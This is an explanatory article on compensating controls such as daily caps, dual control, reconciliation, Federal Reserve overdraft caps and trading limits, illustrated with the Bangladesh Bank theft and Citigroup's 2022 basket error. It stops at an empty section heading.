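# Compensating Controls in Security Engineering and Automated Pipelines

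## What a compensating control is

A compensating control is a safeguard that makes up for another safeguard that is missing, weak or has failed. Accountants, bank regulators and security engineers all use the term, though not always for the same thing. For example, before a bank sends a transfer, it verifies that the person ordering it is the account holder, usually with a password and a one-time code. It also caps how much can leave the account in a day, which limits the loss if verification fails. Suppose the account holds £20,000, the cap is £1,000, and a thief gets past the verification on Monday. He can take £1,000 that day and £1,000 on Tuesday. If the customer notices the payments early on Wednesday and has the bank freeze the account before he takes more, £18,000 remains.

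The verification is a preventive check, a test that can block an action before it takes effect. Its miss rate is the share of bad actions that it lets through. If a thousand thieves try and ten succeed, the miss rate is 1%. The cap is a downstream limit, which restricts how much harm an action can do once it has passed the check or met none. It applies to customers and thieves alike because the bank cannot tell them apart at that stage. The cap does little to make theft less likely, except perhaps by making the account a poorer target. It limits how much a successful thief can take per day, and the number of days depends on how soon somebody notices.

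SUNY New Paltz's guide to internal control, *Preventative and Detective Controls*, separates preventive controls, which stop errors and irregularities before they happen, from detective controls, which find them afterwards. A preventive control takes most of its effort at the design stage, while a detective control costs money for as long as it runs. *Types of Security Controls* (2020), a short study note, adds corrective controls, which restore a system after damage. In the bank example, the text message telling the customer about a payment is a detective control, and recovering the money is a corrective one.

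Designers can rely on one of these more than another. Ross Anderson, a security engineer who previously worked in banking, explains the reasoning in *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of his textbook. A bank that guarantees a loan made by another bank may learn of a fraud only when the borrower defaults and the money is gone, so it concentrates on prevention and may require two managers to sign. Cashiers handle cash all day and can easily take some, so the bank relies more on detection and counts the money every evening before they go home.

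A cap fits this scheme a little awkwardly. It is preventive, since the bank refuses any payment that would go over it. But the bank refuses that payment because of its size, without checking whether it is honest, and payments under the cap go through whether they are honest or not. "Compensating" is a different kind of label because it describes how one safeguard relates to another. Preventive, detective and corrective controls can all be compensating.

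### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit is one that the person or program it restrains cannot override, whereas a soft limit only gives a warning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) provides for one of each in instant euro transfers, which must reach the payee's account within ten seconds. The soft limit requires the bank to compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer. If the two do not match, the bank must warn the customer but may not stop them from proceeding. The hard limit is a maximum that customers may set per day or per transaction, and the bank must refuse any order that would exceed it. Banks in the euro area have had both duties since 9 October 2025.

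The preamble to the regulation provides that customers should be able to change or lift their maximum at any time, with immediate effect. The maximum therefore protects against typing mistakes and against a program that can send payments but cannot change the settings. Against a thief who has the customer's full log-in, it is only as strong as whatever check protects the settings page. US bank regulators, who issue joint guidance through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), addressed a similar problem in 2011. The FFIEC's *Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* called for stronger controls on the administrators of business accounts than on ordinary users, because administrators can change access rights and limitations. It suggested, among other things, a further authentication step before such a change takes effect.

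The name check is due to become stricter. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced an agreement in November 2025 that will require banks to refuse a payment and inform the payer when they find a mismatch. Banks will also have to offer spending limits and blocking measures. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, formally adopted the package on 29 October 2026, according to *Ue*, an Italian wire report from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of Parliament's final vote. The regulation's measures start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, so for now European customers can still ignore a mismatch warning and make the payment.

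### Two senses of the term

The narrower sense of "compensating control" comes from standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes baselines, which are sets of controls that organisations start from, graded by how much damage a breach of the system could do. An organisation that cannot apply one of these controls has to put something else in its place. NIST defines compensating controls as those "employed in lieu of the controls in the baselines" that "provide equivalent or comparable protection for a system or organization". The idea is settled. NIST's glossary entry *compensating security control* lists four older wordings, and all of them include "in lieu of".

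NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) gives the usual reasons for a substitution, which are that the required control is technically infeasible, costs too much for what it does, or harms the organisation's work. For example, a device lock shuts a user out until they log in again. On some real-time systems, a lock at the wrong moment, such as on a control-room screen during an emergency, would be worse than no lock, so the organisation can use extra physical security instead. Where the obstacle is old technology, the substitute may last only until the system is updated. The organisation must justify the substitution and accept the remaining risk. Auditors and industry standards have their own tests for whether a substitute is good enough.

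Bank regulators have used the term in the wider, engineering sense, in which a compensating control backs up a first control that is present but fallible. The appendix to the 2011 FFIEC supplement, titled "Threat Landscape and Compensating Controls", includes software to detect unusual payments, confirmation of transfers over a second channel such as the telephone, and limits on the volume and value of what a business customer can do online. Hardly any of these measures replace the log-in check; banks use them alongside it because it sometimes fails.

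The FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, which replaced the supplement in August 2021, contains both senses. The engineering sense appears in its description of layered security, which combines preventive, detective and corrective controls "to compensate for potential weaknesses in any one control", with transaction amount limits among the examples. The other sense, substitution much as NIST understands it, appears where the regulators recommend multifactor authentication "or controls of equivalent strength" if a bank's own risk assessment finds single-factor authentication inadequate. NIST also recognises the engineering idea, but calls a group of mutually reinforcing controls a "capability" and notes that one control in the group can fail without the capability failing. The difference is mostly one of vocabulary, but it causes confusion when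 an engineer and an auditor discuss the same safeguard.

An audit can be compensating in either sense. A small organisation may have too few people to separate duties, so the same employee approves payments and records them. NIST gives more frequent auditing as one possible replacement. The audit is then compensating in the standards' sense, because it replaces a control that the organisation cannot apply. A large bank has enough staff to split the work so that most frauds need two people to collude, but it still carries out audits. Anderson describes inspectors who arrive at a branch without notice and insist that all the books balance before anyone leaves. That audit backs up a control that is already in place, in case two people do collude.

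More frequent audits also limit the loss, much as a cap does. Suppose a dishonest clerk can take £500 a day unnoticed until the next audit, which always finds the theft. With an audit every five working days, the clerk can take at most £2,500 before being caught. With one audit a year, or every 250 working days, the limit is £125,000. Real audits sometimes miss theft, so these limits are less exact in practice.

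Both senses matter in what follows, but the engineering sense matters more. In that sense, a compensating control typically backs up a check by limiting the consequences if the check fails.

### Why a check needs something behind it

The daily cap inconveniences honest customers, but it is useful because no verification is perfect. The FFIEC wrote in 2011 that "virtually every authentication technique can be compromised". One threat it had in mind was malware that sits between the customer and the bank. After the customer logs in with the right password and one-time code, the malware alters the payment or adds another. A one-time code is generally good for only 30 to 60 seconds, but that does not help if the thief uses it in real time.

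Some thieves can get payments approved without malware. Feezan Hameed stole at least £113 million from business customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain between 2013 and 2015, and only £47 million was recovered. According to Anderson, two corrupt members of staff picked out suitable companies, typically medium-sized firms with more than £1 million in their accounts. Hameed logged on as the customer and set up a batch of payments, each for a large five-figure sum. He then phoned the owner or financial controller, said he was from the bank, and read out a couple of recent transactions as proof. In return, he asked the victim to prove their identity by generating a code on their security device, which released the batch.

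The check worked as designed. The right person produced a genuine code on the right device, but for the wrong reason. A more complicated code would not have helped. A low daily cap on total transfers out of the account would have, even if nobody at the bank realized that the phone call was deceptive. Such a cap would also have burdened a firm with a large payroll, which is the usual objection to a low cap.

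A limit matters more when a process is automated, because a program can repeat a mistake faster than a person can notice it. If a clerk copies a supplier's account number wrongly and sends £100 to a stranger, the supplier will probably complain before there is a second bad payment. A program with the same wrong number that sends £100 every second would lose £60,000 in ten minutes. A hard cap of £5,000 a day would stop it after 50 payments, in under a minute, even if nobody was watching.

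Banks have experienced this change. They used to post transactions to their ledgers overnight in a batch, and as they move to real-time processing, Anderson observes, "things can go wrong more quickly". He also thinks automation is making theft by insiders rarer but larger. When most bank employees worked in branches, banks in the English-speaking world dismissed about 1% of their staff each year, typically for embezzling a few thousand dollars. In one case from the automated era, a single clerk who reset passwords changed the one AT&T used for its HSBC account, and his accomplices moved more than $20 million offshore, which was never recovered.

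Speed also makes payments harder to correct. There is almost no time to recall a transfer that arrives in ten seconds, and EU lawmakers gave this as a reason for requiring the name check. Slower payments do not always allow much more time. According to Anderson, a company in the United States that does not notice a fraudulent payment by the next day usually has no redress.

### How a limit differs from a second check

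Compensating controls in the engineering sense belong to a broader security principle called defence in depth, under which a system should have several layers of protection so that no single failure exposes everything. Defence in depth also covers adding a second check of the same kind as the first, which makes harm less likely, whereas adding a limit reduces how much harm can occur.

In the earlier example, ten of the thousand thieves get past the verification. Suppose each would empty an account of £20,000. If the bank adds a second code that stops half of those ten, the remaining five steal £100,000 in total. If the bank adds the daily cap instead, and customers still notice after two days, all ten thieves succeed but take only £2,000 each, or £20,000 in total. The cap does better on these numbers, though a good enough second check would reverse the result. However, no second check can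 change the worst case for a single account, because a thief who gets through both checks can still take the whole £20,000. A limit such as the cap reduces what software engineers call the blast radius, which is everything that one faulty or hostile action can damage.

A second check of the same kind may not stop even half, because a victim who has read out one code to a convincing caller will probably read out another. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or one attacker defeats two safeguards that were counted as separate. How much protection two safeguards give together depends heavily on how likely such a failure is. Anderson gives the example of companies that require two clerks to approve a payment. It is hard to corrupt both clerks but easier to take over both their computers. If all the firm's machines have the same configuration and updates, the method that works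 on the first may well work on the second.

Limits also have a weakness, which the same thieves exploit. Since a bank may look more closely at large transactions, they make many four-figure payments and hope to finish before the company notices. Anderson puts the proceeds of a typical attack at half a million. A cap on each payment doesn't prevent this, because every payment is under it. A cumulative limit bounds the loss by capping the total over a period or a series of actions. The FFIEC's 2011 list therefore includes limits on both individual transactions and the account's aggregate exposure.

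## Origins in bookkeeping, dual control and caps on bank transfers

The oldest of these safeguards come from bookkeeping. As trade revived in the Middle Ages, some businesses grew too large for the owner's family to supervise, and the owners had to hire managers from outside. Double-entry bookkeeping developed to control the risk that these managers would steal. According to *Banking and Bookkeeping*, historians have found double-entry records kept by Jewish merchants in twelfth-century Cairo, though the first book on the method did not appear until 1494.

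The firm records every transaction twice, crediting one book and debiting another. Suppose it sells a customer $100 of goods on credit. It posts a $100 credit to the Sales account and a $100 debit to the Receivables account, which records what customers owe. When the customer pays, the firm credits Receivables and debits Cash. If everyone does this correctly, the credits and debits across all the books cancel out at the end of the day. If the clerk who keeps Receivables wrote $10 instead of $100, the books are out by $90 and somebody has to find out why.

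In all but the smallest firms, a different clerk kept each book, so a clerk who falsified one needed an accomplice to falsify another. Banks compare each cashier's ledger with the banknotes in the tray. This is a form of reconciliation, the comparison of two independent records of the same events to find errors or fraud afterwards.

Double entry only catches errors that leave the books not matching. If both clerks write the same wrong amount, or if the firm charges the wrong customer, the books still balance. They also balance if a bartender pockets the price of a drink and writes nothing down. James Ritty owned a saloon in Dayton, Ohio, and his employees stole from him. In 1879 he patented a cash register, the "Incorruptible Cashier", to address this kind of theft. It had a bell that made a sale hard to hide and a paper tape that recorded it.

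Banks' computers still use the double-entry principle. A programmer who wants to add $1,000 to his own account has to take it from another one, because creating it from nothing would unbalance the ledgers. An imbalance would set off an alarm and stop some processing, and inspectors would look for the cause. However, Anderson warns that the ledgers in some systems are just different views of a single database. Someone with physical access and a database editing tool might then bypass the controls by changing both sides at once. This would be a common-cause failure, because the two books are not independent.

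### Dual control and functional separation

A task can be divided in two ways so that one dishonest employee cannot complete it alone. One is dual control, in which two or more people must act together to authorise a transaction. The classic military example is a nuclear command system in which two officers must turn their keys simultaneously, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both. The bank guarantee from the previous section is a civilian example. Guarantees are especially prone to fraud because the lending bank watches the account while the guaranteeing bank stands to lose the money, so a borrower with a forged guarantee can take his time.

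Functional separation splits a transaction into different tasks done by different people. *Banking and Bookkeeping* gives the example of corporate purchasing. A line manager decides to buy something, a purchasing clerk raises the order, and a store clerk records the goods' arrival. When the invoice comes, an accounts clerk checks it against the order and the store's receipt, then prepares a cheque for the accounts manager to sign. If a manager invents an order to pay a friend's company, the store clerk has no goods to record, so the invoice has no matching receipt.

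Functional separation has an advantage over a second signature because it brings in separate evidence. Two managers who sign the same form may have read the same false account, and the second may sign because the first did. The store clerk can check whether the delivery came. This is probably one reason why, as Anderson observes, controls work best when the roles are complementary parts of the existing business process.

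The purchase also leaves records. The line manager sees the cost on a monthly statement, the manager's boss reviews the accounts, and internal and external auditors may examine them later. If they find a fraud, the company's lawyers may try to recover the money. Anderson summarises this as "prevent – detect – recover". The right balance among the three depends on the application, as the guarantees and the cashiers in the previous section illustrate. Anderson adds that a company that relies on quick detection because prevention is hard should also pursue the money vigorously enough to deter future thieves.

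Separation of duties fails when the designers overlook a step. One bank did not audit changes of address, and a cashier discovered that he could change a customer's address, issue an extra bank card, and then change the address back, all without an accomplice.

Companies also adopt controls for poor reasons. A typical company has a checklist of about 300 internal controls. The four largest accountancy firms press these checklists on their audit clients and add to them after each new incident or regulation. Anderson thinks many of these controls exist for formal compliance rather than to reduce risk. His example is making staff change their passwords every month, which auditors still recommended in 2020 even though NIST had withdrawn the advice.

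### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987 Dave Clark, a computer scientist, and Dave Wilson, an accountant, published a formal model of the security policy that bookkeeping systems had been following since the 1960s. It protects the integrity of records and has little to do with keeping them secret. These are its main parts:

| Part | What it does | Example in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Holds data that only approved procedures may change | An account balance |
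| Unconstrained data item | Holds input that the system has not yet accepted | Details typed from a paying-in slip |
| Transformation procedure | Changes constrained data and keeps it valid | A transfer that debits one account and credits another |
| Integrity verification procedure | Tests whether constrained data is valid | A test that the books balance |
| Access triple | Links a user, a procedure and the data on which the user may run it | A clerk may enter payments on customer accounts but not approve them |
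| Audit trail | Records enough to reconstruct each change, and permits additions only | A log of who paid what, and when |

The system must also authenticate users, and only security officers may change the lists of who can do what. The triples enforce separation of duties. For a payment that needs two managers, the system has to record that one has approved it and that the other's approval is still pending.

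The model ensures that each procedure preserves a property such as balance, but not that the transaction is the right one. Anderson writes that it "doesn't stop you paying cash into the wrong bank account". Suppose a customer brings $100 to the counter and the teller types the wrong account number. The system credits $100 to a stranger and debits the cash ledger by $100, so the books balance. The teller was authorised to make the entry, and the audit trail is complete.

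The rules also require "an appropriate separation-of-duty policy" without specifying what would be appropriate, and Anderson found little systematic discussion of that question in the accounting literature either. The rules do not limit the size of a mistake, since a $100 million transfer to a stranger preserves the balance just as well as a $100 transfer. A bank could write a maximum into its transfer procedure, but the model does not require one.

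### The owner's review in a small firm

A small firm may not have enough staff for all of this. In a shop with one bookkeeper, the same person writes the cheques, enters them in the books and compares the books with the bank statement. If the bookkeeper writes a cheque to himself and records it as a payment to a supplier, there is nobody else in the process to notice.

Auditors accept that small firms work this way and look for something that makes up for it, usually a review by the owner. For instance, the bank may send its statement directly to the owner, who reads it before the bookkeeper does and asks about any unfamiliar payee. The owner knows the suppliers and has a reason to care, and the bookkeeper cannot easily alter a statement that comes from outside the firm. Because the review happens after the payment, it does not prevent the first theft. Like a regular audit, it limits how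 long a theft can continue, but only if the owner keeps reading the statements.

Auditors call such a review a compensating control. They were using the term by 2004, when the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, included it in its Auditing Standard No. 2. Seven years later, the FFIEC put the term in the title of its appendix on internet banking. The practice itself is surely much older.

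### Floor limits and offline cash machines

In the owner's case, a second check makes up for a missing one. Card companies instead used a limit in place of most verification, because for decades shops had no quick way to ask the customer's bank about every purchase. They set a floor limit, the amount above which the merchant had to telephone for authorisation. Below it, the merchant compared the signature with the one on the card, perhaps looked for the card number in a printed list of stolen cards, and accepted the payment.

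A floor limit caps the loss on each purchase but not the total. Suppose the limit is £50 and a stolen card takes a week to appear on the printed list. A thief who makes ten purchases a day at £49 each can spend £3,430 in that week without any shop telephoning the bank. Contactless payments without a PIN work on the same principle.

Cash machines had a similar problem when they worked offline, either by design or because the line to the bank was down. They could check the PIN but not the balance, so the bank capped how much a customer could withdraw. To stop customers from exceeding the cap by using several machines, some systems recorded the amount already withdrawn on the card's magnetic stripe. But a thief who made 40 copies of a card with a £100 daily allowance could withdraw £4,000, because each copy carried its own record. Machines connected to the bank avoid this by using one central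 record for all withdrawals from the account.

### The Federal Reserve's caps

Banks extend credit to one another in much the same way, in far larger amounts. During the day, a bank may send more over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between US banks, than it has in its account, because it expects other payments to come in before the evening. The Federal Reserve calls the temporary negative balance a daylight overdraft. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Request for public comment on five sets of proposals* (1986), daylight overdrafts on the large payment networks, including private ones, frequently exceeded $80 billion a day. Transfers of government securities added another $60 billion or more.

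The danger was that a bank might fail during the day with its account still overdrawn. Because Fedwire payments are final, the Federal Reserve would have to cover the payment and bear any loss (Federal Reserve, 2012). On private networks, the receiving banks bore the risk. They often let customers use incoming money before the sending bank settled at the end of the day, and if it never settled, they might be unable to pay their own debts.

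In May 1985 the Federal Reserve announced a policy of limits for both Fedwire and private payment networks. Banks that ran daylight overdrafts from Fedwire transfers had to adopt a net debit cap, a ceiling on how far overdrawn they could be. On private networks, each bank also had to set bilateral credit limits, which capped how much each of the other banks could owe it, and the network had to reject or hold any payment that would breach a limit.

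Suppose Bank B limits its exposure to Bank A to $50 million. By noon, A has sent B $170 million and received $130 million, so B's exposure is $40 million. If A then tries to send another $15 million, the exposure would reach $55 million, so the network holds the payment until B has sent A at least $5 million. This limit protects B but not the network as a whole, because A could still owe $50 million to each of 20 banks, or $1 billion in total. A net debit cap limits A's combined position across all the banks, for example to $300 million.

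Bank transfers were capped because nobody can verify during the day that a bank will still be solvent that evening. The caps complemented a slower check, in which banks assessed their own creditworthiness and controls to determine how large their caps could be.

In 1985 the Federal Reserve left overdrafts from securities transfers out of the caps because it feared disrupting the market in government debt. In December 1986 it proposed to include them. Each bank could either count these overdrafts towards its cap or pledge the incoming securities as collateral and count only the part the collateral did not cover. The Federal Reserve would value the securities at 3% to 5% below their market price, in case they fell before it could sell them. It would deduct up to another 10%, with larger deductions for banks that had weaker controls over their securities business.

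The same package included a proposal to cut the existing caps by 25% from June 1987 and a question about whether the Federal Reserve should charge for overdrafts. The Federal Reserve began charging in 1994, at an annual rate of 0.24%, and total daylight overdrafts fell by about 40%. This suggests that many banks had been borrowing well within their caps because the credit was free. The Federal Reserve raised the fee to 0.36% in 1995 but did not raise it further because it feared unwanted effects on the market.

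A review in 2000 found that a small number of financially healthy banks regularly reached their caps, delayed payments as a result and in some cases turned away business. From 2001 the Federal Reserve let certain banks pledge collateral to overdraw beyond their caps. Since 2011 it has charged nothing for overdrafts that collateral fully covers, and an annual rate of 0.5% on the rest.

### How the caps work today

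A bank's net debit cap is a multiple of its capital, and the multiple depends on the bank's category. The multiples below come from the Federal Reserve's *De minimis cap FBOs*, a text of the policy from early 2023, and match those in the 2012 guide. The last column shows the cap for a bank whose capital measure is $1 billion.

| Category | Multiple of capital | Cap for this bank |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.25 | $2.25 billion |
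| Above average | 1.875 | $1.875 billion |
| Average | 1.125 | $1.125 billion |
| De minimis | 0.4 | $400 million |
| Exempt from filing | 0.2, or $10 million if that is less | $10 million |
| Zero | 0 | $0 |

Most banks are in the exempt category and have little paperwork to do. To get one of the top three categories, a bank must assess its own finances, credit policies and operating controls, including whether those controls are sufficient to prevent losses from fraud or system failures. A bank with the lowest rating on any one of these cannot have a positive cap.

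A bank can sometimes exceed its cap, because the Federal Reserve monitors minute-by-minute overdrafts after the fact (Federal Reserve, 2023). The regional Reserve Bank may then contact the bank, and it can lower the cap, demand collateral or, in extreme cases, cut the bank off from Fedwire. If a Reserve Bank thinks a bank exposes it to excessive risk, for example because the bank is in poor financial condition, it also monitors the account in real time, with or without the bank's consent, and rejects or delays certain payments that would breach the limit.

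The Federal Reserve has since become interested in real-time rejection as a protection against fraud. In October 2017 it started a pilot for banks with less than $50 billion in assets, rejecting any Fedwire payment that would take the sender over its cap, unless the bank had opted out. The Federal Reserve's *Policy on Payment System Risk and Expanded Real-Time Monitoring* (2018) explained that a rejection gives the bank another opportunity to verify that the payment is authorised and genuine. A fraudulent payment that passed the bank's own verification is therefore returned for a second check if it would take the bank over its cap.

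The 2018 document asked for comments on making real-time rejection compulsory for every bank. The main objection was gridlock. To avoid rejections, a bank might hold back its payments until money came in, and the banks waiting for those payments might then hold back their own. The Federal Reserve checked the idea against the roughly 133 million transfers that the affected banks sent in 2016. Real-time rejection would have stopped fewer than 0.003% of them, or about 4,000, and only about 5% of the banks would have had any rejections. This count did not include knock-on effects, such as a bank being unable to pay because another bank's payment to it had been rejected.

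These figures are reassuring about disruption but less so about fraud, because a limit that legitimate payments almost never reach leaves a thief plenty of room. About 80% of banks used less than a quarter of their overdraft capacity even at their peak. If a bank with a $400 million cap is $100 million overdrawn when a thief gets in, the thief can send $300 million before the first rejection. If the bank instead has $500 million in its account, the thief can send $900 million, because the cap limits only what the bank borrows and the thief can spend the bank's own money first.

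Real-time rejection is still voluntary for healthy banks. As of January 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Payment System Risk* page offered forms for opting out and back in, for both Fedwire and FedNow, the Fed's newer instant payment service.

In May 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed special payment accounts with stricter limits, aimed at institutions that focus on new payment technology, including some that issue digital tokens backed by dollars. Holders would get no overdraft and could use only services that block overdrafts automatically. Several commenters objected that this excludes the Federal Reserve's batch payment system, which firms use for payroll and bills. The Federal Reserve answered that giving these accounts the full range of services would undermine their purpose of minimising risk. An outline from December 2025 also limited the overnight balance to $500 million or 10% of the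 holder's total assets, whichever is less, which would incidentally reduce how much a thief could take at night.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves tried to take $951 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. An overdraft cap could not have stopped the payments that went through, because they drew on money the central bank already had in the account.

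The thieves had broken into Bangladesh Bank's network and obtained the credentials for its terminal on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment orders. On the evening of Thursday 4 February, after the staff in Dhaka had gone home for the weekend, the thieves sent 35 orders to the New York Fed. The orders passed SWIFT's authentication because they came from the right terminal with the right credentials. The Fed at first rejected all 35, only because they lacked details of the banks along the route. The thieves added the details and sent the orders again.

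This time five orders, worth $101 million in total, went through. The New York Fed held the other 30, worth about $850 million, for manual review, reportedly because of a coincidence. The thieves had chosen a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also in the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. The sanctions filter was designed to detect sanctioned firms rather than stolen money, but it stopped 89% of the attempted theft by value.

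One of the five payments, for $20 million, was meant for a foundation in Sri Lanka. The thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", a bank along the route questioned the spelling, and the money went back. The other four, worth $81 million, reached accounts in Manila opened under false names the year before.

Bangladesh Bank's staff could notice such payments by comparing the messages they had sent with a paper record of SWIFT messages that a printer in Dhaka produced automatically. The thieves' malware interfered with the printer and deleted records from the bank's own database. The payment orders and the evidence for reconciling them depended on the same system, so one break-in compromised both.

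Weekends and a holiday slowed the effort to stop the payments. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, the New York Fed was closed on Saturday and Sunday, and Monday was a holiday in the Philippines for the Lunar New Year. Bangladesh Bank's requests to stop the payments had reached the Manila bank by Tuesday morning, but the branch still released most of the money that day. Much of it went into casinos. A casino operator returned about $15 million later in 2016, leaving Bangladesh Bank about $66 million short.

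A hard cumulative limit would have reduced the loss even though every message looked genuine. If the New York Fed had allowed at most $25 million a day from this account to private recipients, the thieves could have taken no more than that on the Thursday, whatever street address the payments listed. A central bank has to make very large payments, so the limit would have needed exceptions for recipients such as other central banks. To take more, the thieves would have had to send the money through one of those recipients.

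## The preventive check and how it misses

The New York Fed's sanctions filter stopped most of the Bangladesh Bank payments by coincidence. To stop bad actions reliably, a preventive check needs a rule or model of what is acceptable, the facts to compare with it, and the power to refuse. For example, a bank might hold any payment above £1,000 to someone the customer has never paid before, until an employee has telephoned the customer. To apply this rule, the check needs the payment amount, a list of the people the customer has paid, and the power to hold the payment.

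Each of these can let a fraud through. A thief who sends £900 doesn't trigger the rule. If the list of past payees is wrong, the bank checks the payment against false information. If the bank shows a warning instead of holding the payment, a customer who believes the thief's story can click past it.

### Misses and false alarms

Besides missing some bad actions, a check can raise false alarms by blocking good ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of good actions that it blocks. Suppose that in one day customers send 10,000 honest payments to new payees and thieves send 10. The bank can set its threshold at different levels:

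| Bank holds payments above | Honest payments held | False-alarm rate | Frauds missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 7 | 70% |
| £1,000 | 500 | 5% | 3 | 30% |
| £250 | 2,000 | 20% | 1 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold catches more frauds but also holds more honest payments, because frauds and honest payments overlap in size. With the same rule and the same facts, the bank can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A better rule or an extra fact can reduce both. For example, if the bank also knew that a payee had opened their account yesterday, it could hold fewer payments and catch more frauds.

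The best setting depends on what each error costs. Suppose each phone call costs the bank £5. Lowering the threshold from £1,000 to £250 adds 1,500 calls to honest customers, which cost £7,500. It also catches two more frauds, but each is for £1,000 or less, so the change saves at most £2,000 and isn't worth it.

Fraud is also rare, so most alarms are false even when the check is fairly good. At the £1,000 threshold, the employee who makes the calls reaches about 71 honest customers for every fraud and could easily stop listening carefully.

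### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London trading subsidiary had many checks in place on 2 May 2022, when a trader tried to sell $58 million of European shares. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm, and each published a detailed account in a *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader was hedging part of a client's trade by selling a basket, a group of shares that a firm trades together. The order program had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the program created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

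The trader checked for a mistake by looking at a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the previous day's price. That day the price feed was down, and the program used a price of -1 instead. The field showed -58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 the program opened a single pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks, which cancelled the orders that triggered them, produced 65 of the warnings. The other 646 came from soft blocks, which the trader could override. One button cancelled the whole basket and another overrode all the soft warnings, and the trader clicked the second without scrolling down. The $100 million soft limit on the whole basket had produced a warning at the bottom of the list.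 Because of the missing price data, this warning gave no figure and read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

Both regulators criticised this pop-up, but a better layout might not have been enough. The trader also clicked OK on a second pop-up, a final confirmation that showed the number of orders and their total value, about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended.

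The hard blocks, which applied to each stock separately at $2 billion or 200 million shares, had removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The remaining 291 orders averaged about $670 million each and passed. A cap on each payment with no cap on the total has the same weakness.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had applied a hard limit to the value of a whole basket since 2013, but the London desk had no such limit. The FCA concluded that New York's 2022 limit of $4 billion would have cancelled every order, even though it was almost 70 times the value of the trade that the trader intended. A hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume would also have worked, but Citigroup applied it only to orders sent directly to an exchange, not to those sent through its trading algorithms. By 13 May it had added both blocks in London and cut the limit per stock to $250 million.

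The missing basket limit would have raised few false alarms at Citigroup, because few legitimate baskets come near $4 billion. The soft limits were far tighter, at $50 million per stock and $100 million per basket, and were probably much easier to trigger by accident. A trader on the same desk who clicked past the pop-up in an earlier incident, in November 2020, explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data and limit prices. A firm can combine tight soft limits for doubtful orders with a loose hard limit for absurd ones.

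Citigroup had other warnings. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders in the region were overriding soft blocks appropriately. In a separate system for quoting prices to clients, the maximum value was effectively a soft limit because traders could raise it themselves. They changed it about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that the firm's policy required, raising it 31 times.

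### Why Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion

Of the $196 billion that the trader released, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion, or 0.7%. The FCA traced what happened to the rest:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Removed by hard blocks in the order program | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
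| Suspended by the trading system after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still live when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader had sent the basket to a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, which splits a large order into small pieces and spreads them over the day, selling more when the market usually trades more. The algorithm started at 08:56:40, and the trader cancelled at 09:10:30. By then it had sold part of almost every order, but most of the day's schedule remained.

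Neither regulator worked out how much the slow pace and the suspensions each limited sales, but a rough estimate is possible. Most of the large European exchanges close at 16:30 London time. If the algorithm had sold the whole $189 billion at an even pace until then, it would have sold about $5.8 billion in the first 14 minutes. If it had worked only on the 42 orders that the system never suspended, it would have sold about $0.75 billion. The actual figure lies between the two, as expected if the system suspended the other orders partway through. The slow pace therefore seems to have limited sales more than the suspensions did, since it would have held them to roughly 3% of the total even without any suspensions.

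The algorithm's schedule was in effect a rate limit, a cap on how much can happen per unit of time, although nobody had planned it as one. The FCA lists the blocks in the order program, the controls in the trading system and the real-time monitoring as the controls that mattered that day, but not the schedule. Traders choose VWAP to avoid moving the price, and this trader could have chosen a faster strategy.

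One of the planned controls was weaker than it should have been. The trading system suspended sales of a stock when its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup raised that percentage from 5% to 15%. The change was reasonable at the time because the 5% limit would have caused many false alarms, but nobody reviewed it for two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

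A slow pace helps only if somebody uses the time to act. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk six minutes before the mistake. Within six seconds, the trading system sent that desk 284 alerts about very large orders, and the desk did not escalate them. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it phoned other trading desks and checked newswires to find the cause. A second team, whose software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled and followed up four hours later.

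The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk report showed Citigroup $800 million short, and the figure was growing quickly. It should have shown the bank about $1.1 billion long, meaning that it would gain if shares rose. By then an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid fines totalling £61.6 million for breaking rules that included a duty to have suitable trading limits.

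### Checks that were not there

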